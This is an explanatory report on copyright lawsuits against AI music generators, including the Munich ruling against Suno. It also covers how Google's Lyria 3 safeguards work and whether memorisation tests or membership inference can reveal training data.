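The other surviving claim is about YouTube's "rolling cipher", which keeps changing the hidden address of each media file to stop outsiders downloading it. Justice alleges that Suno got around the cipher with stream-ripping software, which saves streamed music as permanent files. Saylor had allowed the same claim in the major labels' case two days earlier. In April a New York judge allowed it against Udio, which had argued that the cipher controls copying rather than access, according to Bloomberg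 Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026). There is no obvious equivalent claim over music that Google took from YouTube, because Google runs the cipher and already has the files.

None of these orders decided whether training is fair. Suno can still raise fair use later, and so can Google.

### The European exception and its opt-out

In the European Union, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive allows anyone, including a company, to copy works for text and data mining, which means using software to find patterns in large collections. The developer pays nothing, but must have lawful access to the works and may keep the copies only as long as the analysis requires. It must also leave out any work whose owner has reserved the right to mine it. For material on the internet, the reservation must be machine-readable, for example in a file that tells automated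 programs not to copy a site.

In a case brought by a photographer, courts in Hamburg have accepted that building a dataset for AI training can fall within the European copyright exceptions, according to Bristows. If the exceptions also cover training on music, musicians' work can be copied unless they opt out in the right way.

Google could easily show that it had lawful access to songs that their owners put on YouTube. Whether those owners have opted out of training is harder to settle. YouTube's terms and its instructions to crawlers forbid scraping, but they are aimed at outsiders, and Google is unlikely to accept that they restrict its own use. YouTube's setting for AI training doesn't apply to Google either, so independent musicians have no obvious place on the site to reserve their rights against Google. Record companies can do so elsewhere, as Sony Music did in May 2024 when it published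 a declaration opting its catalogue out of AI training. Google has not said whether it checked for such reservations before training Lyria 3.

### What the Munich court decided about Suno

GEMA sued Suno in January 2025 over six songs, including "Forever Young", "Daddy Cool" and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno accepted that it had trained on them and had stream-ripped the recordings from YouTube. The dispute was about the music rather than the lyrics.

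People working for GEMA entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style, without describing the melody or harmony. They repeated the prompt until Suno produced something close to the original. One song took four attempts and "Atemlos durch die Nacht" took 176, according to PPC Land. The judges themselves compared the results with the originals and refused to appoint an expert.

The court concluded that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorised the songs. The stored version did not have to be exact, since an MP3 file also discards detail and still counts as a copy. Because Suno kept its model on servers in Germany, the court found that it had made copies there. The court also held Suno responsible for the tracks the model generated, since a prompt with no musical instructions could not have determined the tune.

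Suno could not rely on the text and data mining exception, for two independent reasons. Keeping a song inside a model goes beyond analysing it, and Suno never had lawful access because it broke through YouTube's rolling cipher. The judges added that complying with the EU's AI Act does not settle whether a developer has infringed copyright. Google could therefore publish a full summary of Lyria's training content and still be liable for the copying.

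### How a German court reached training in America

Suno trained its models in the United States, and German courts would not normally hear a claim about copying there. But a German law on collecting societies allows GEMA to bring all its claims against one infringer in a single court. An EU regulation required the judges to apply the law of the country where the copying took place, so they studied US copyright law themselves and considered each of the four fair use factors.

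All four fair use factors counted against Suno, according to SKW Schwarz. The court found that the disputed tracks were not transformative because they closely resembled the originals, and it treated the stream-ripping as a sign of bad faith. It considered the Anthropic and Meta rulings different because nobody had shown copied output in those cases. It ordered Suno to stop copying the six songs for training within the United States.

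Its reasoning on market harm is less convincing in one respect. The judges noted that Suno had 2.21 million visitors in a single month of 2024, so the harm would be significant even if only one prompt in 176 produced a close copy. With one prompt per visitor, that would be:

2,210,000 ÷ 176 = about 12,600 close copies a month

But GEMA got its copies by typing in the lyrics of famous songs, which most visitors presumably don't do. The court had better evidence in YouTube tutorials on how to make cover versions with Suno.

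Suno said the ruling rested on "a fundamental mischaracterization" of its technology and of US law, and that it was considering an appeal, according to iMusician's *End of Year Deadlines for Digital Music Distribution 2026*. Web searches found no report that Suno had appealed, but they also found no coverage of the question after early September. German law normally gives the losing side a month from receiving the full judgment to appeal, so Suno has probably decided by now.

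Other European courts may not follow Munich. According to PPC Land, the High Court in London found in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images. OpenAI has appealed against an earlier Munich ruling about song lyrics, according to GEMA's *Court rules in favour of music creators*. The EU's highest court is also considering memorisation and the text and data mining exception in a Hungarian publisher's case against Google over Gemini. Bristows expected an adviser's opinion in that case in September 2026, while Reed Smith (2026) expected the ruling then.

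### Could the Munich ruling apply to Lyria 3?

The Munich court's reasoning on memorisation could apply to Lyria 3, which Google offers in Germany through Gemini. If the model had stored a protected song and Google kept a copy of the model on a German server, the judges would presumably treat the storage as an infringement, however Google had obtained the recording. But they would first need proof that the model had stored the song. Suno had admitted training on the six songs in its case, while Google has not named any songs it used. The judges also accepted that "not all models memorize their training data", so they would not assume that Lyria does.

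GEMA's method might not work on Google's model because it relied on entering the original lyrics, and The Next Web reports that Lyria 3.5 blocks requests for copyrighted lyrics. This filter may stop users from getting a close copy, but it doesn't remove anything the model has already stored. Under the Munich court's reasoning, Google could therefore infringe even if the model never outputs a copy of the song, though this would be much harder to prove.

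The findings about stream-ripping are less likely to matter, at least for music from YouTube. Google could also cite any licence that GEMA has given YouTube, and the two sides would then argue about whether it covers training.

Independent musicians could benefit from the ruling only indirectly. Collecting societies can use the law that allowed a Munich court to consider training in the United States, but Bristows notes that publishers and record labels cannot. Sam Kogon could not use it to take his claim over American training to Munich, but a German collecting society could include such training in a lawsuit over songs it manages.

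## Can the music Lyria 3 makes show what it was trained on?

The music Lyria 3 makes can rarely show what the model was trained on, and then only in part. A close copy of a known song would be good evidence that Google had trained Lyria 3 on some version of it, but web searches found no published example. Google's filters also make such copies harder to find. Researchers have tests that estimate whether a particular song was in a model's training data, but the most realistic ones do little better than guessing on models trained on large collections. None of these methods can show whether Google had permission to use a song.

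### Google's four safeguards

Yawili and Hamed Torres did not explain how Gemini turns an artist's name into "broad creative inspiration". Gemini might replace the name with a description, such as "gravelly male voice, upright bass", before passing the prompt to Lyria. A convincing result could then come from descriptions of the singer in Gemini's training text, even if Lyria was never trained on the singer's records. Or Lyria might respond to the name itself, which would suggest that the name appeared in some of its training captions. A listener could not tell which had happened. Lyria 3.5 blocks requests for particular artists' voices, The Next Web reported.

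Google also uses filters to "check outputs against existing content". Such a filter needs a library of songs and a similarity threshold, and Google's posts describe neither. The posts also don't specify whether the filter recognises only copied recordings or also familiar melodies played on new instruments. Reporting works only if the owner of a copied song comes across the track, and many tracks made in Gemini are presumably never shared.

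Google has explained the SynthID watermark best. The software converts the sound wave into a spectrogram, a grid showing how strong each frequency is at each moment, and uses it to add a pattern that people can't hear. The mark is in the sound itself, so deleting the file's title and other labels does not remove it. Google DeepMind designed it to survive added noise, MP3 compression and changes of speed. A detector can scan a track for the pattern piece by piece, so Gemini can report which seconds carry the mark, according to PPC Land.

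The detector also has to avoid false alarms. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how the version for pictures does this. The watermark is a hidden string of ones and zeros, and the detector counts how many it recovers correctly. An unmarked picture would match about half of them by luck, so the developers set a threshold that only one in a thousand such pictures would reach. With a 20-digit string, for example, an unmarked picture would match 17 or more digits about 0.13 per cent of the time. The audio version may work differently.

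All four safeguards would work the same way whether Google had licensed every recording or none. A filter can stop a copy from reaching a user, but it does not remove the song from the training data. Loevy & Loevy object that listeners cannot hear the SynthID watermark, so they get no sign that Google built the system on copyrighted work. Listeners would not learn that from an audible mark either, unless Google added information about the training data.

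### Measuring memorisation

A model can copy a recording exactly, or reproduce its melody, chords or rhythm in a new performance. Audio fingerprints can find exact copies. To find looser ones, researchers borrow methods for recognising cover versions, according to *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches* (2026).

In 2023, Google tested one of its models, MusicLM, for both kinds of copying. Agostinelli and colleagues picked random examples from MusicLM's training data and gave the model MuLan's description of each one, in some trials along with up to ten seconds of the music in coded form. MusicLM then generated codes for the next five seconds. The researchers counted an exact match only if all 125 codes matched those in the real recording. This happened in fewer than 0.2 per cent of cases, even with the ten-second opening.

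For approximate matches, they compared the mix of codes in the two passages, ignoring the order, and used a threshold that unrelated music would almost never pass. They reported a match for 1 per cent of the examples. (Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, put the figure at around 10 per cent of certain outputs, which conflicts with MusicLM's own summary.) The closest matches tended to be monotonous passages, which may look alike simply because they contain so little variety. Still, a small percentage of a large collection is a lot of music:

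5,000,000 clips × 1% = 50,000 clips

MusicLM's users, who typed descriptions, could not repeat this test. The researchers had the training recordings and could give the model the opening of a song, which makes copying more likely. But the test may also miss copies. In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tried a similar test on MixAudio, which generates individual instrument parts. Listeners had confirmed 32 copies among 171 suspicious parts. The test found one of the 32 copies and wrongly flagged 33 unrelated parts. The team's own tool, musicDNA, which compares compositions, found 29 of the copies.

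Nearly all of these researchers work for Neutune, the company behind both MixAudio and musicDNA. Three of them were the listeners, and musicDNA had helped to choose the 171 parts, so the comparison favours musicDNA. MixAudio also uses different codes from MusicLM. The result is still a good reason not to treat MusicLM's 1 per cent as an upper limit.

Another of their findings matters more for Lyria. MixAudio had clearly memorised one recording, and it reproduced that recording in all eight attempts when the researchers supplied the same inputs as in training. When they removed the backing music from those inputs, it reproduced the recording in none of eight attempts. A model can therefore store a song that almost no ordinary prompt would make it reproduce.

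Other developers have reported little or no copying. Stability AI's researchers listened to the 50 outputs closest to their training data, some of which came from a set of 11,000 random prompts, and found no copies (*Stable Audio Open*, 2024). YuE's developers gave their open song generator excerpts and lyrics from 1,200 training examples and compared the resulting songs with the originals. They reported that the two were much less alike than cover versions of the same song (*YuE*, 2025). But according to *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026), other researchers later got YuE to replicate songs by giving it the songs' lyrics. A broad sample presumably misses some of the songs that a model has learned best.

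Modrzejewski and colleagues note that few developers measure memorisation. Google DeepMind reports no such test in Lyria 3's model card, although it lists evaluations of sound quality, vocals and how well the music follows a prompt. It does mention removing duplicates from the training data, which should reduce memorisation because models tend to memorise repeated examples.

### Copies as evidence in the Suno and Udio cases

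When record companies sued Suno and Udio in 2024, the two had not disclosed their training data either. The record companies used the generators and offered outputs that closely resembled well-known songs as evidence that those songs were in the data. Two songs can easily share four chords by chance, but a long melody with the same phrasing and unusual turns is very hard to explain unless the model learned it. Suno later acknowledged training on tens of millions of recordings, so the inference was sound in its case.

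A copied melody is weaker evidence about a particular recording. The model could have learned "Johnny B. Goode" from one of its many covers, which would matter to the song's publisher but not to the owner of Chuck Berry's recording. Matching words prove little if the user typed them in, and a language model may have learned a famous song's lyrics from text alone. The method also works best for hits. According to research summarised by Modrzejewski and colleagues, audio models memorise more when the training set is smaller, so a little-known song that appears once in a huge collection is unlikely to be recognisable in the output. The musicians suing Google mostly have songs of that kind.

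Google's output filter weakens this evidence further, because outsiders see only the tracks that pass. Suppose Lyria copied a song in one of every 10,000 tracks, and the filter caught 99 per cent of the copies. For a researcher who made 10,000 tracks, the chance of seeing at least one copy would be:

Without the filter: 1 − 0.9999^10,000 = about 63%

With the filter: 1 − 0.999999^10,000 = about 1%

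These rates are invented, but any effective filter both protects songwriters from copies on the market and removes the best evidence that Google used their songs. If Google keeps a record of the tracks it blocks, that record would reveal far more about the training data than the tracks it releases. Filters can also fail. Modrzejewski and colleagues report that independent researchers have got around lyric filters in commercial song generators and found that the generators had memorised songs.

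### The one published test of Lyria 3

Web searches found no academic test of Lyria 3 for memorisation, and only one informal report. In Tech-ish's *We Made Songs With Gemini. They Came Back With Stock Music Watermarks* (2026), Dickson Otieno wrote that five tracks from Gemini included the spoken line "Purchase your track today", which no prompt had asked for. Sellers of stock music put lines like this over free previews so that nobody can use them without paying, and give buyers a file without them.

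Otieno concluded that watermarked previews were probably in the training data. Otieno also recounts a similar case involving images, Getty Images' lawsuit against Stability AI, in which experts on both sides agreed that an image generator produced Getty's watermark because it had learned from watermarked photographs. An output filter might also let a spoken advert through, since the music around it can be new.

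However, the report comes from a small technology site and gives neither the prompts nor the total number of tracks, and no other outlet seems to have repeated the test. A language model writing the lyrics could have produced the line by itself, though it would be odd for the same advert to appear in five songs.

Even if the line came from the training data, it doesn't identify the source. Otieno suggests a stock library, a licensed collection that Google cleaned badly, or online videos. Online videos deserve more attention than the article gives them, because many independent producers use YouTube to post instrumental tracks they hope to sell to singers, with spoken tags like this one. If Google trained on those videos, it could argue that YouTube's terms gave it permission, and the producers would be in much the same position as the musicians who are suing.

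### Testing for a particular song

Membership inference is a way to test whether a model's training data included a given recording, even if the model never copies it. A model usually behaves a little differently with material it was trained on. For a diffusion model, the tester can add noise to a song and measure how accurately the model removes it. An unusually small error suggests that the song was in the training data.

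*Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues, 2025) reports several such tests on open models, mostly with recordings of everyday sounds. *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that disturbs a half-denoised song until it sounds clearly worse. Songs from the training data tended to withstand a stronger disturbance. The tests in both papers require access to a model's internals, and Google does not give the public access to Lyria 3's.

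*Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to test whether a song was in a music generator's training data. It requires only the ability to enter prompts, which any Gemini user has. A program writes a caption for the song, prompts the generator with the caption, and compares the resulting music with the song. The researchers trained the program on two generators with known training data and then tested it on a third.

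| Test | Model | Access to internals? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chow and colleagues | MuseGAN, which writes notes rather than audio | Yes | About 50% success, the same as guessing |
| Proboszcz and colleagues | AudioLDM2, trained on 29,500 hours | Yes | Ranks a training clip above an outside clip 49–55% of the time (guessing: 50%) |
| Proboszcz and colleagues | TANGO, trained on 46,000 short clips | Yes | Same measure, up to 71% |
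| Liu, Zhang and colleagues | MusicLDM, a latent diffusion model | Yes | Finds 13–14% of training clips, with 1% false alarms |
| Liu, Yu and colleagues | Stable Audio Open | No | 98.6% accuracy, with 1.9% false positives and 1.0% false negatives |

Musicians need a way to identify songs used in training, but the last result probably overstates how well the program does this. All the songs from the training data came from existing music collections, while all the "outside" songs came from another AI generator, which the researchers used to match the two groups in style. The program may therefore have learned to tell AI-made music from other recordings. Its best version relied on fine acoustic detail, where generators often leave traces. The researchers concede that part of the signal may depend on how they built the comparison group.

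The results from Proboszcz and colleagues strengthen this suspicion. Liu, Yu and colleagues also reported 97.5 per cent accuracy on AudioLDM2, without access to the model's internals. Proboszcz and colleagues had that access, used real recordings for both groups, and did little better than chance. The comparison isn't exact because the two teams used different recordings and methods, but a musician checking Lyria would also be testing real songs.

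Even a test that beats guessing can mislead. Take the 14 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false alarms for MusicLDM, and suppose musicians submit 10,000 songs, of which 100 were in the training data. The test would find 14 of those and wrongly flag 99 of the other 9,900:

14 ÷ (14 + 99) = about 12%

Only about one in eight flagged songs would have been in the training data. The share would be much higher if half the submitted songs had been in the data, but nobody outside Google knows which assumption is closer to the truth for Lyria.

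Testing many recordings together works better, because small signals add up. Proboszcz and colleagues needed 20 ten-second samples to detect the use of a collection in TANGO, 300 in AudioLDM2 and 900 in a sound generator called AudioGen. The samples could not all come from one album, even though 300 of them last only 50 minutes, because clips from the same album are too alike to count as separate evidence. The tester also needs an equal number of similar recordings that were certainly not in the training data, such as unreleased songs. The researchers think most individual artists would have too few recordings. A record company could have enough, but it would still need Google to open the model. If a court ordered Google to do that, the court could order it to produce the list of recordings instead.

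### Tracing a track back to its sources

Attribution is a harder problem than membership. It means working out which songs shaped a particular output, and by how much, which would help in sharing out royalties. Kim and colleagues distinguish between three approaches. Some researchers estimate how a track would have changed if the model had never learned from a certain song, but they can check the estimate only by retraining the model without that song. Others search the training data for songs that resemble the output, though resemblance does not prove influence. Kim and colleagues prefer the third approach, in which the generator works from chosen recordings and logs which ones it used.

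Such logs would help pay musicians in a new system, but they would not show what Lyria has already been trained on. They also don't cover a song that a model reproduces from its training rather than from the chosen recordings.

In *TrueMuse*, Yu and Liu (2026) tested attribution methods that need no access to a model's internals. They gave three music generators extra training on known tracks so they could check the methods' answers. Accuracy varied widely with the type of prompt, the amount of training data and other factors, and they concluded that "attribution remains challenging". A musician could not rely on these methods to claim a share of a Lyria track.

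### Would finding no copies clear Google?

If researchers made a million tracks with Lyria 3 and found no copies, Google could fairly say that its safeguards worked, but not that it had licensed the training data. *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) describes how developers can steer a model away from memorised material while it is making a track, without changing what the model learned from. Copies can also be hard to find even when a model has stored a song, as GEMA's 176 attempts at one song on Suno showed.

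A copied recording in Lyria's output would not prove that Google trained it on unlicensed music. Neutune trained MixAudio on a catalogue it had licensed, and MixAudio still reproduced a recording from that catalogue. If Lyria reproduced one of Sam Kogon's songs, he could show that Google had probably trained on it, but Google could still answer that he had licensed the song to YouTube.
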